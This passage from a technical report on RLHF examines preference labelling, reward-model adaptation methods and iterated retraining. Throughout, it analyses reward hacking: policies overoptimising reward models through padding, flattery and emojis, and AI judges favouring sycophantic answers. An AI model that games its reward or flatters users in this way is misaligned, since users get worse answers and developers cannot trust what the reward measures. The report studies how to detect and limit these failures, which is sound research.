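which makes q about 75%. A majority of three such people would be right about 85% of the time. All three would agree on 44.5% of pairs, and would be right on 97% of those.

Whether the extra labels are worth buying depends on how they are used. In the three-annotator experiment described earlier, Nie and colleagues also compared three versions of the training labels. The table gives accuracy on test pairs with unanimous labels.

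| Training labels | Reward model that scores one answer at a time | Model that reads both answers together |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new pairs | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Only pairs with unanimous labels | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One randomly chosen label for every pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

One label per pair worked about as well as three, at a third of the labelling cost. Random mistakes largely cancel out when a reward model learns from many pairs, and a unanimity rule discards every pair on which people differ. With the same budget, a developer could label three times as many pairs once each, which would probably help more, though the experiment did not test this. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is a matter of taste and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. For image generation, where the task is to decide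 whether a picture suits the conversation, they keep only the pairs on which several reviewers agree.

On test pairs, however, single labels can hide real progress, as they did at Meta. If each test label is right 75% of the time, a reward model whose true accuracy rises from 80% to 90% appears to gain only about five points. It is therefore reasonable to buy one label for each training pair and three for each test pair.

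Adding labellers doesn't correct mistakes that they all make. If three labellers enjoy compliments, they will all prefer the flattering response, and if none of them clicks on links, they will all accept a false reference. To find such errors, developers need a separate set of response pairs that specialists have judged with more time and better information. If labellers often disagree with the specialists on one kind of prompt, developers have a reason to correct the instructions before collecting more preferences.

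### When the guidelines change

Suppose a company decides that its assistant should stop flattering users and rewrites the labelling guidelines. Labellers chose the flattering comment in 70% of 10,000 relevant pairs under the old guidelines, and choose it in 30% of 2,000 new pairs under the new ones. Across all 12,000 pairs, the flattering comment is preferred 63% of the time, so a reward model trained on them learns to score it 0.55 higher than the alternative. To match the new guidelines, the model should score it 0.85 lower.

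When the guidelines change, the same pair would get opposite labels before and after. In the loss of coverage described earlier, by contrast, the old labels remain correct but concern answers unlike those the current policy gives. Nothing in the data shows which guidelines applied to each pair, so training averages the two labels. Developers can avoid this by storing the version of the guidelines with each label. They can then have people judge a few hundred old pairs again under the new version, relabel or remove the kinds of pair on which the judgments change, and keep using the rest.

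Nie and colleagues' reward models learned each new batch without getting worse on earlier ones, which the team credits to stable guidelines. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training on deliberately inconsistent batches. The guidelines were not entirely fixed either. After version 12 of the chatbot overused emojis, the team adjusted the guidelines and the mix of data, and emoji use fell in the next three versions.

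A change of workforce can have the same effect even if the guidelines stay the same. Bai and colleagues' group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved. Giving every new labeller the same 200 or so pairs to judge would show whether a change in the labels came from the people or from the policies.

### Releasing a batch

Before training on a batch, Touvron and colleagues set aside 1,000 of its comparisons as a test set, enough to measure accuracy to within about three points. Developers should make this split by conversation. Otherwise, one turn of a conversation can end up in the training data and the next in the test set, which makes the reward model look more accurate than it is. Developers should also record the date, the labeller and the policy that wrote each answer for every pair, so that they can trace a fault and later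 decide how much weight to give older data.

Collecting small batches early limits the damage from mistakes. The first Llama 2 batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. If the instructions had been wrong in the first week, Meta would have lost 0.4% of the eventual comparisons. Because the batches grew, the last three supplied 45% of the total, so the pool leaned towards recent policies without any reweighting. Developers don't have to train a new policy after each batch. Meta made five main RLHF versions from its 14 batches.

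Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. He also warns that data that don't fit directly into the training pipeline often go stale before anyone uses them. A team should therefore run a complete trial with a few hundred pairs before the first large delivery.

### Cost and speed

The online phase of Bai and colleagues' project produced about 4,400 comparisons a week. Llama 2 averaged about 101,000 a week across helpfulness and safety. At an assumed three minutes per comparison, the last Llama 2 batch alone took about 12,500 hours, equivalent to more than 300 people working full time for a week.

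How developers pay workers also affects the data. Bai and colleagues hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, was much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. On Upwork they could easily pay by the hour, which they found better for encouraging very high-quality conversations.

Prices are harder to find than speeds. Lambert gives the example of a $500,000 contract but doesn't say how many comparisons it covers. It would work out at $25 each for 20,000 comparisons and $5 each for 100,000. He gives no separate price for experts, but he says developers have to book labellers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and the companies that supply them tend to favour large or prestigious customers.

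Booking labellers in advance is awkward when the team wants to compare answers from current policies. If training runs late, the labellers still arrive on the agreed date, and the team has to collect comparisons from a policy it doesn't trust. The team may not be able to postpone the work, because the supplier has already assigned the labellers to other customers for the following weeks. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

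### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Large companies publish little about how much of their preference data still comes from people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. He says many teams new to RLHF use AI labels or ready-made reward models and collect no human preferences.

Meta's character chatbot is a clear recent example of a product that depends on human comparisons. Through its last version, in April 2025, preferences from trained annotators were the main reward signal. Nie and colleagues also had millions of real conversations, which they used to train models to predict when a user would click thumbs up or keep talking. The predictions proved unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often clicked thumbs up on the final answer and not on the useful clarifying question before it, so the predictor scored long answers above questions.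 Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor rewarded flattery. The team kept the predictions only as an extra score for choosing fine-tuning examples.

When a program can check an answer, developers can make preference pairs without labellers. In mathematics, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "start every sentence with the letter g", Lambert describes generating one answer with the instruction and one without it, then labelling the first as better. For qualities that people can describe but a simple program can't test, developers can have a model grade answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

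The Llama 3 data fit this division of labour. General English made up 82% of the human comparisons, while coding, reasoning and tool use together made up about 13%. The high cost of experts could also explain the difference. Lambert says the other main uses of human work are now writing prompts and tackling tasks at the limit of what models can do.

For the cover letter, a program can check whether the assistant noticed the wrong company name, but it takes judgement to decide whether the criticism is tactful without being flattering. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did. A developer could still use an AI labeller for most of these pairs, but would need enough human comparisons to measure that bias on the current policy's answers.

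## Adapting a reward model without new human labels

A developer can generate thousands of answers from the current policy overnight, paying only for computing. Several methods use those answers, or the policy's probabilities, to adapt a reward model trained on old human labels. These methods are nearly as cheap as a narrow fix but are meant to correct the scores of everything the policy now writes, as a full round of preference collection does.

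### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old pairs, but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likelier to write. With π₁ for the starting policy, πᵢ for the current one, and y₊ and y₋ for the preferred and rejected answers to prompt x, the weight of a pair is

w = [πᵢ(y₊|x) πᵢ(y₋|x)] / [π₁(y₊|x) π₁(y₋|x)]

and training lowers the average over the old pairs of

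w × [−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))]

This method is called importance weighting. If a pair makes up 1% of the old data but would make up 90% of the new, its weight is 90, so it counts for 90% of the weighted data. With enough old pairs, the weighted average loss equals the average loss on newly labelled pairs from the current policy. People's preference between two given answers hasn't changed, so it cancels out of the weight.

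In the padding example, suppose the early policy added no extra sentences to 49.5% of its answers, two to 50% and five to 0.5%. The current policy does so in 5%, 50% and 45% of its answers. Leaving out the few pairs that compare no padding with five sentences, the weights are:

| Pair | Share of old pairs | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding against two sentences | 99% | 0.10 | 10% |
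| Two sentences against five | 1% | 90 | 90% |

Without weights, the best linear reward model has a slope of 0.94, as before. With weights, the slope is −0.74, the same as newly labelled pairs in these proportions would give. The reward model now wrongly judges responses with no padding against those with two sentences of padding, because no straight line fits both kinds of pair, but the current policy seldom produces that comparison.

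The correction makes the result depend on very few labels. Out of 1,000 old pairs, ten carry 90% of the weight, so the whole set is about as informative as 12 equally weighted pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight is 90, the same guarantee therefore requires about 8,100 times as many pairs as it would with equal weights.

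Now suppose the early policy had added five sentences to only one answer in a million. There is then an 82% chance that a set of 100,000 old pairs contains no such answer. In that case, every informative pair compares no padding with two sentences and has the same weight, so the slope stays at 1 and the reward model still rewards padding. If the set does include one pair of two sentences against five, that pair's weight is 450,000, at least 45 times that of all the other pairs together. The reward model then depends on a single label, which has a 5% chance of being wrong under the Bradley-Terry rule.

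Weights for language models easily become extreme because the ratios are multiplied across every token. If each token in a pair of 106-token answers has become 5% more likely under the current policy, the pair's weight is about 31,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap each weight at 10 and raise it to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. This turns a weight of 31,000 into 1.002 and a weight of 1/31,000 into 0.990. Pairs that the policy has become even less likely to write get lower weights, but most weights probably stay close to one.

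### Gains from reweighting

Ackermann and colleagues trained policies in three stages and retrained the reward model with new weights before the second and third. The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold reward model scored higher than the data set's reference answers.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
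| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from single runs. The largest gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. In another test, which used the small language model GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. No people judged the answers. The method added about 19% to the training time.

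Part of the gain came from a change to the KL penalty. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues measured it from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing only the penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Their ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so the remaining 4.2 points could come from retraining alone, without the weighting, or from chance.

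The method also requires the probability that the starting policy assigned to each old answer. A developer who pools comparisons from several policies would have to store each policy's probabilities, and human-written answers have no such probabilities.

### Spreading out the scores of current answers

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues, introduced MetaRM, which uses current answers directly. They found that the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt moved closer together during PPO training, and took this as a sign that the model could no longer tell the answers apart. The scores could also have moved closer because the answers had become more alike, as they usually do in RLHF.

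To restore the differences, they sample five answers to each prompt from the current policy and measure the spread of their scores:

J = (2/k²) × sum over all pairs of σ(|r(x, sᵢ) − r(x, sⱼ)|)

Here k is the number of answers and sᵢ is one of them. Each training step takes the reward model's parameters θ and moves them temporarily in the direction that increases J:

θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ)

It then computes the ordinary loss L on old labelled pairs at θ′ and uses the slope of that loss to update the original parameters:

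θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′)

The constants η and α set the sizes of the two steps. For small η, L(θ′) is approximately L(θ) + η∇L · ∇J, so lowering L(θ′) favours reward models in which widening the gaps between current answers also improves the fit to the old labels.

J uses absolute differences, so it contains no information about which answer is better. If the reward model scores a flattering answer 0.2 above a frank one, the temporary step widens that gap, because that is the quickest way to raise J. If the frank answer is better, only the old labels can correct the order.

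Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for several rounds, adapting the reward model before each round. People compared its answers with those of the model before RLHF, on 100 prompts per task, without knowing which model had written which. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons the RLHF-trained model won, then the percentage it lost.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
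|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 / 19 |

Win rates rose for three rounds on dialogue and four on summaries. The later drops are small enough to be chance, though win rates judged by GPT-4 fell in the same rounds. People preferred outputs from the best MetaRM round to those from ordinary PPO by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries.

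These are the best human evaluation results for any method in this section, but some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than from adapting the reward model. The main results include no control with the same number of rounds of ordinary PPO. Dou and colleagues also chose the best round for the comparison, which favours their method slightly if they chose it on the same prompts.

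### Making old and new answers look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, which tries to make the reward model represent old and new answers in the same way. A second, small network, the critic, learns to tell labelled old answers from unlabelled new ones using the reward model's internal vectors. The best separation it can achieve estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two groups, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce this distance while still fitting the old human labels.

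Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound:

error on new answers ≤ error on old answers + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance

K limits how quickly the score can change from one answer to another. In the padding example, suppose the old answers are split evenly between zero and two sentences of padding, and the new ones between two and five. With a slope of 1, the right-hand side is 0.12 + 1.25 = 1.37. The error is a probability, so it can't exceed 1 anyway, and a bound of 1.37 doesn't constrain it.

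Bringing the groups together can also match the wrong answers. Suppose the current policy adds either three or five sentences, and readers prefer three, just as they preferred two sentences to none in the old data. DIAL could represent three like two and five like none, which would rank the new answers correctly. It could equally represent five like two and three like none, which keeps longer answers together but ranks them wrongly. Both reduce the distance between the groups to zero, and the unlabelled answers provide no basis for choosing between them. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this risk and illustrate it with a toy task in which the model has to find the odd item in a list of foods.

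Most of their experiments adapt a reward model from one kind of text to another. When they transferred preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy over three Reddit forums rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. With ten labelled examples from a safety data set and about 130,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. In these tests, they compared the reward model's rankings with existing preference labels and did not train a policy.

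The test of drift during RLHF is much smaller. Wu and Choudhury trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse, such as a harmless question about killing a Python process. After each pass of PPO, they generated one answer per prompt and adapted the reward model to those answers. Over three runs, the policy learned faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each answer complied or refused. This is a favourable case because the correct decision depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change as the policy's style drifts.

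### Updating the reward model and policy together

Two methods from 2026 update the reward model while the policy trains. R2M, by Huang and colleagues, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy produces its next token. The hidden states change as the policy changes, so they may help the reward model adjust where the text alone would not, but they contain no human judgment of the answer.

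Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, introduce SAVE, which makes training labels from the reward model's own scores. They add an output V(x) that estimates the average score of the policy's answers to prompt x. In each step, they sample 16 answers, treating those that score above V(x) as good and those below as bad. Training then raises the scores of the good answers relative to V(x) and lowers the scores of the bad ones. Answers that score close to V(x) are ambiguous, so they initially exclude those within 1.1 points of it and reduce this threshold to zero by halfway through training.

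Using V(x) avoids some false comparisons. In one example, the policy gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which the reward model scored 7.47 and 7.72. A simpler method that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would train the reward model to widen this meaningless gap. SAVE counts both answers as good because their scores are above V(x), which is 5.38.

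Starting from a 3-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference pairs, Wang and colleagues report these average accuracies on six reward-model benchmarks:

| Update | With Qwen 2.5 3B as the policy | With Qwen 3 4B as the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on labelled pairs | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring answer against the lowest | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Group's average score in place of the learned V(x) | 69.0% | 68.6% |
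| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4% | 76.5% |

When GRPO trained the policy, SAVE beat further training on labelled pairs by 0.3 points for the smaller policy and 0.9 for the larger. With two similar algorithms, RLOO and GSPO, SAVE averaged 76.8% and 76.5% for the larger policy, which reduces its lead to 0.4 and 0.1 points, so neither gain is secure. The improvements came mainly from benchmarks that test whether a reward model detects subtle errors and resists superficial style. On PPE Preference, the benchmark in the set that tests agreement with human preferences, accuracy went from 68.4% to 67.5% with one policy and 68.6% with the other. The result with the group's average shows that self-labelling can seriously damage a good reward model.

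Wang and colleagues also compared the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and a correction for length. The larger policy won 51.7% of comparisons when trained with GRPO and a fixed reward model, 52.0% with R2M and 53.3% with SAVE. A fresh policy trained against SAVE's finished reward model won 54.2%. A competing team ran R2M, so its figure may not reflect the method at its best.

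### The missing human judgement

Suppose two groups of labellers agree on every old pair, but one group enjoys effusive praise and the other finds it insulting. None of the old pairs contains such praise. The two groups' old labels are therefore identical, so the same training produces the same reward model, policy and unlabelled answers. Any method that uses only this information adapts the reward model the same way for both groups, and the result must be wrong for at least one of them.

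This limits what an adaptation method can guarantee, though the method might still help in practice. If a reward model ranks most current answers correctly, its own scores can provide useful labels, and the old labels may contain evidence that ordinary training failed to use. Such methods could therefore correct a poor fit to the old data. They help much less with faults that the labels never addressed or that the labellers introduced.

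SAVE can reinforce such a fault. In the padding example, a reward model with a slope of 1 gives a score of 2 to an answer with two extra sentences and a score of 5 to an answer with five. V(x) is 3.5, so training treats the longer answer as good. The loss for this pair is 0.40. If the slope doubles, so that the reward model favours padding twice as strongly, the loss falls to 0.10. Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that their loss rises as the policy finds answers that the reward model scores wrongly, but that assumption fails here.

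Treating the policy's most frequent answer as the best has a similar weakness. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten answers to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning and labels one from the largest group as preferred. If 98% of comments on cover letters open with praise, the one labelled as preferred will usually open with praise too. In their own implementation, the method did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings.

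Importance weighting keeps the human labels unchanged, but resetting the KL penalty to measure from the latest policy can amplify a fault that remains in the reward model. In the earlier calculation, a bonus of 0.2 for flattery multiplied the odds of flattery by about 55. Resetting the penalty at each of three stages would multiply the odds by about 55 each time, or about 163,000 in total, if each stage reaches its optimum.

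The published tests say little about this objection, because few of them asked people to judge the new policy's answers:

| Method | What it uses from the current policy | Compared with | Judge of the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Its probabilities for old answers | PPO, GRPO, DPO and others | A gold reward model, and GPT-4.1 nano in one test |
| MetaRM | Five answers per prompt | The model before RLHF, PPO and DPO | People and GPT-4 |
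| DIAL | One answer per prompt | PPO with a fixed reward model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| R2M, as run by Wang and colleagues | Hidden states | GRPO with a fixed reward model | GPT-4.1-mini |
| SAVE | 16 answers per prompt | GRPO, R2M and others | GPT-4.1-mini |

Even the human judgements of MetaRM measured overall preference, so they might not reveal a fault that people enjoy, such as flattery. AI judges can also favour such faults, as the three that preferred sycophantic answers did.

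A developer who adapts a reward model without new human labels can still buy some to test it. About 500 human comparisons of the current policy's answers would measure the model's accuracy to within roughly four percentage points. Scoring the same pairs with the old and adapted models would show whether the adapted one agrees better with people's choices. If the test covers flattery, the labellers would also need explicit guidelines about praise.

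## Retraining over several rounds and what it achieves

When a new batch of human comparisons is ready, the developer trains a new reward model and then a new policy. From the second round on, the developer has to decide which old and new comparisons to train on, whether to combine the new reward model with earlier ones, and whether to continue from the latest policy or start again from an earlier one.

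Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested all three choices in a simulation. The policy started as a 410-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on example answers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better one. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) on these choices, then trained the policy against it with PPO. Throughout, they used the gold model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

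Their KL penalty was so weak (β = 0.0001) that a policy 200 nats from its starting point would lose only 0.02 points of reward. Policies could therefore drift much further than those of Stiennon and colleagues, which makes overoptimisation easy to see but also makes the simulation more extreme than ordinary training.

### Which comparisons to keep

In the earlier padding example, readers like up to two extra sentences and dislike any more. The first round compares answers with no padding and two sentences of padding. The policy trained on those pairs pads too much, so the second round compares two sentences with five. The second reward model then depends on which pairs the developer uses:

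| Pairs used | Straight-line reward model | Reward model with a bend at two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None against two (first round) | Slope of 1, so every extra sentence helps | Right up to two sentences, a guess beyond |
| Two against five (second round) | Slope of −1, so every extra sentence hurts | Right beyond two sentences, a guess below |
| Both, in equal numbers | Slope of −0.19, so every extra sentence hurts slightly | Right everywhere |

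If the developer trains a linear reward model on only the newest preference pairs, the policy goes from too much padding to none, and a third round can bring the excess padding back. Training on the old and new pairs together solves the problem only if the reward model is flexible enough to fit both sets.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to choose the preference pairs for training each round's reward model: using only the newest 1,000 pairs, drawing 1,000 pairs in equal shares from all rounds so far, and pooling everything. In each case they used the newest reward model and restarted the policy from the fine-tuned base. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the starting policy. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policies collapsed to negative gold scores, but by the fourth round the scores stayed positive under all three options.

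The runs that used only the newest pairs are good evidence that fresh answers help. In the fourth round, the reward model learned from 1,000 pairs, just as in the first, and the policy started from the same place. The main difference was that a later policy had generated the answers, and this was enough to prevent the collapse. However, this configuration was run with only four seeds.

The advantage of pooling is harder to interpret, because pooling also means more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 pairs and the others had 1,000. Training on an equal number of pairs drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the newest pairs, so most of the advantage probably came from having more data. Extra pairs are particularly valuable at this scale, since reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance in Gao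 and colleagues' experiments. A company that already has several hundred thousand recent comparisons might gain much less by adding old ones.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) provides some further support for mixing old and new pairs, as the policy did better with a mixture than with either kind alone. The labels in that experiment did not come from people, so the result does not show how long human judgements stay useful.

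Pooling takes more computing because the reward model's training set grows every round. Over four equal rounds, the developer trains on ten batches' worth of pairs instead of four. The extra computing usually costs little compared with collecting the labels. Pooling also assumes that the labelling guidelines haven't changed.

### Combining reward models

A developer can also carry information forward by keeping the old reward models. With k models, the simplest combination is the average of their scores:

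r(x, y) = [r₁(x, y) + … + r_k(x, y)] / k

Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the k scores instead, so an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly. Both methods require running all k models during policy training. Averaging the models' weights takes less compute because it produces a single reward model.

In the padding example, suppose the first reward model gives an answer with p extra sentences a score of p, and the second gives it 4 − p. The average is 2 for every answer, so the combined model can't distinguish between them. The lower of the two scores is p for up to two extra sentences and 4 − p after that, which equals the true reward. But each model's zero point is arbitrary. If the second model scored every answer two points higher, the lower score would peak at three extra sentences instead of two. Developers who use worst-case optimisation therefore have to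 put the models' scores on a common scale.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, Wolf and colleagues found that averaging scores or weights did no better overall than using the newest model alone. Earlier researchers had reported better results from averaging weights, but they combined models trained on similar data, whereas each of Wolf and colleagues' models had learned from a different policy's answers. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging scores and worst-case optimisation both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooled data.

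If the old comparisons are available, it seems simpler to pool them and train one reward model. Combining models makes more sense when the developer has an old reward model but no longer has its data.

### Where the policy starts again

A policy can continue from its latest version, restart from the fine-tuned base, or start somewhere in between. Wolf and colleagues tested an in-between method that mixes the weights of two models:

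new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous final policy

With η = 1, the policy continues from where it stopped. With η = 0, it returns to the previous start.

Restarting each round from the fine-tuned base was the most robust option. When the policy continued from its latest version, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The reward models in those runs used equal samples from all rounds. With the same sampling rule, policies that restarted each time improved every round. Mixing the weights gave steady average improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly didn't recover, and the results remained worse than those from restarting.

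Overoptimised policies are hard to recover because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If the assistant opens 98% of its comments on cover letters with praise and the developer samples 16 comments on one letter, there is a 28% chance that at least one opens without praise. If the assistant opens with praise 99.9% of the time, the chance is 1.6%, so even a perfect reward model would seldom have such a comment to reward. If the fine-tuned base opens with praise half the time, almost every group of 16 will contain some comments that open with praise and some that don't.

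Restarting means the policy has to relearn everything useful from the earlier rounds. It also limits how far the policy can improve, because the policy gets only one round's training steps before the next restart. Wolf and colleagues suspect that mixing weights could match or overtake restarting after more than four rounds, and mixing did improve considerably with the larger reward models. A developer who prefers to continue from an earlier policy should stop each round early, before the policy loses the variety it needs to change its behavior.

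### Abilities lost and habits kept

Meta found a different problem with Llama 2. It trained each new version from the same base model, using rejection-sampling fine-tuning for the first four. In this method, the latest version generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the new version is trained to imitate the selected answers.

For version 3, Meta used only answers that version 2 had written. Version 3 was worse than earlier versions at some things, such as writing rhyming lines in poems, probably because a model restarted from the base learns these abilities mainly from the chosen examples. If version 2 seldom wrote a good rhyme, version 3 had few to learn from, even if the reward model still recognised good rhymes.

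Meta then began to include the best answers from all earlier versions, including the first two. It reports that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the lost abilities, but gives no figures. Answers from old policies can therefore remain useful as training examples after developers stop asking people to compare them. People found the rhyming problem by reading outputs, so other losses may have gone unnoticed.

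Bad habits can also persist when developers train each new version from the same starting model. Nie and colleagues start each version of Meta's character chatbot from Llama 3.1 70B, but many of the training prompts are conversations that contain replies by earlier versions, and language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns. To test this, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that emojis could not directly earn a reward. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps.

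Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy picked up the habit from the conversation history and amplified it. Alternatively, the reward model may have favoured cheerful answers, and these may tend to contain emojis. Either way, removing a bias from the reward model was not enough, so the team now also cleans the prompts. Developers of the flattering assistant would similarly need to check their training conversations for earlier flattering replies.

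### Why the gains shrink

In the simulation, gains diminished after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design the researchers tried. The gains shrank partly because the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score had narrowed, which left less to correct.

But the newest reward model is always trained on the previous policy's answers, and training against it produces a new policy whose answers nobody has compared. Wolf and colleagues observed the effect of this when they rescaled the scores of the trained and gold reward models to the same average and spread, then measured how much the two distributions differed. The difference shrank while the policy's answers were becoming more like those in the latest training data, and grew again after the policy moved past them. This happened in every round, most sharply in the first.

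Their measure can reveal a mismatch between two reward models but can't establish that they agree, because the models' score distributions could be identical even if one ranked the answers in the reverse order of the other.

Ideally, repeated retraining would settle on a stable reward model. Developers could train a policy against it, collect comparisons of that policy's answers, retrain, and get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem from work on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. The theorem guarantees that retraining converges steadily to a stable model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers.

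That last condition generally fails in RLHF because a small change in the reward for flattery can make flattering answers far more common, as calculated earlier. The loss of a neural network isn't normally strongly convex either. Convergence is therefore possible but not guaranteed. Even a stable reward model could still reward flattery because the labellers like it.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a simulation of repeated rounds, with pooled data and a restart each round. Early rounds amplified a bias and later rounds increasingly suppressed it, but the policy's win rate improved less.

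It is hard to know how many rounds of retraining would benefit a large model. One four-round run by Wolf and colleagues took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus about 18 hours of scoring with the gold model, which explains why they used small models. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to the shape of overoptimisation in their experiments, which supports using a small policy. But Wolf and colleagues' reward models were smaller than the policy and 44 to 100 times smaller than the gold model. Larger reward models did better in every comparison, so the plateau after three rounds might come later, or matter less, at production scale.

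The simulation also kept the source of the labels and the kinds of requests users made fixed. At a company, labelers can tire, receive new guidelines or leave the project, and users can begin to ask for new things. When such changes happen, a later round can be valuable even after an earlier plateau. And since the gold model supplied both the labels and the final measure of quality, if it scored flattering responses higher, more flattery would have counted as an improvement.

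### How companies have reused earlier rounds

Published accounts from Anthropic and Meta agree with the simulation on the main choices:

| | Comparisons used for the reward model | Reward models used in policy training | Where each new policy starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | New ones mixed with old ones | The newest | The model as it was before any RLHF |
| Llama 2 | All of Meta's own on the topic, plus samples of other data | One for helpfulness and one for safety | The same base model |
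| Meta's character chatbot | All batches so far | The newest preference model | Llama 3.1 70B |

None of these projects published a comparison of the alternatives, so their agreement may reflect a common starting recipe more than independent evidence. Llama 2's reward models were also trained on public preference data about other models' answers. Meta saw no harm from this data and kept it, hoping that more variety would make the reward models harder to exploit.

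For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because a reward model can still learn from an old pair that people prefer a frank comment to a mildly flattering one. DPO changes how likely the policy is to write those two particular comments, which is of little use if the policy now writes better comments than either.

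Nie and colleagues on Meta's character team measure the KL penalty from a moving average of the initial and intermediate policies, as a compromise between using the original policy and using the latest one. This lets the policy move further over a long run than a fixed starting point would allow, without resetting the penalty completely at each stage. They don't report a test of this choice by itself.

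### Anthropic's test with equal amounts of data

Bai and colleagues provide the best evidence from human judges that newer comparisons help. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to policies trained only on the earlier data. The test wasn't quite fair, because the newer policies had about 20% more comparisons, better training settings, and a reward model that could process twice as much of each conversation.

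The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained only for helpfulness with the same settings. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers. The other's learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the initial model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly RLHF policies. Crowdworkers compared versions of the two policies from several points in training and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model learned from all three sources.

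The total number of comparisons was about the same, so quantity can't explain the result. But only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies. Another third came from best-of-n sampling, which also produces better answers than the initial model and doesn't require a new round of reinforcement learning. The experiment supports replacing some old comparisons with comparisons of better answers, but it doesn't show how much the weekly updates added.

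The runs differed in two other ways. Each policy's training prompts came partly from its own set of comparisons, so the two policies were trained on different prompts. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, which may have improved the later labels and could account for some of the gain. A cleaner test would have the same people label old and new answers to the same prompts in the same week, then train one policy on each set, using the same training prompts for both.

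The rounds didn't make the reward model's predictions reliable. Bai and colleagues compared its scores with Elo ratings from crowdworkers' choices. A one-point increase in score should correspond to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% chance of winning a comparison. The policies improved during training, but by less than their scores predicted. Distribution shift explained a significant part of the discrepancy, as one would expect if the final policy had again moved beyond the reward model's training data.

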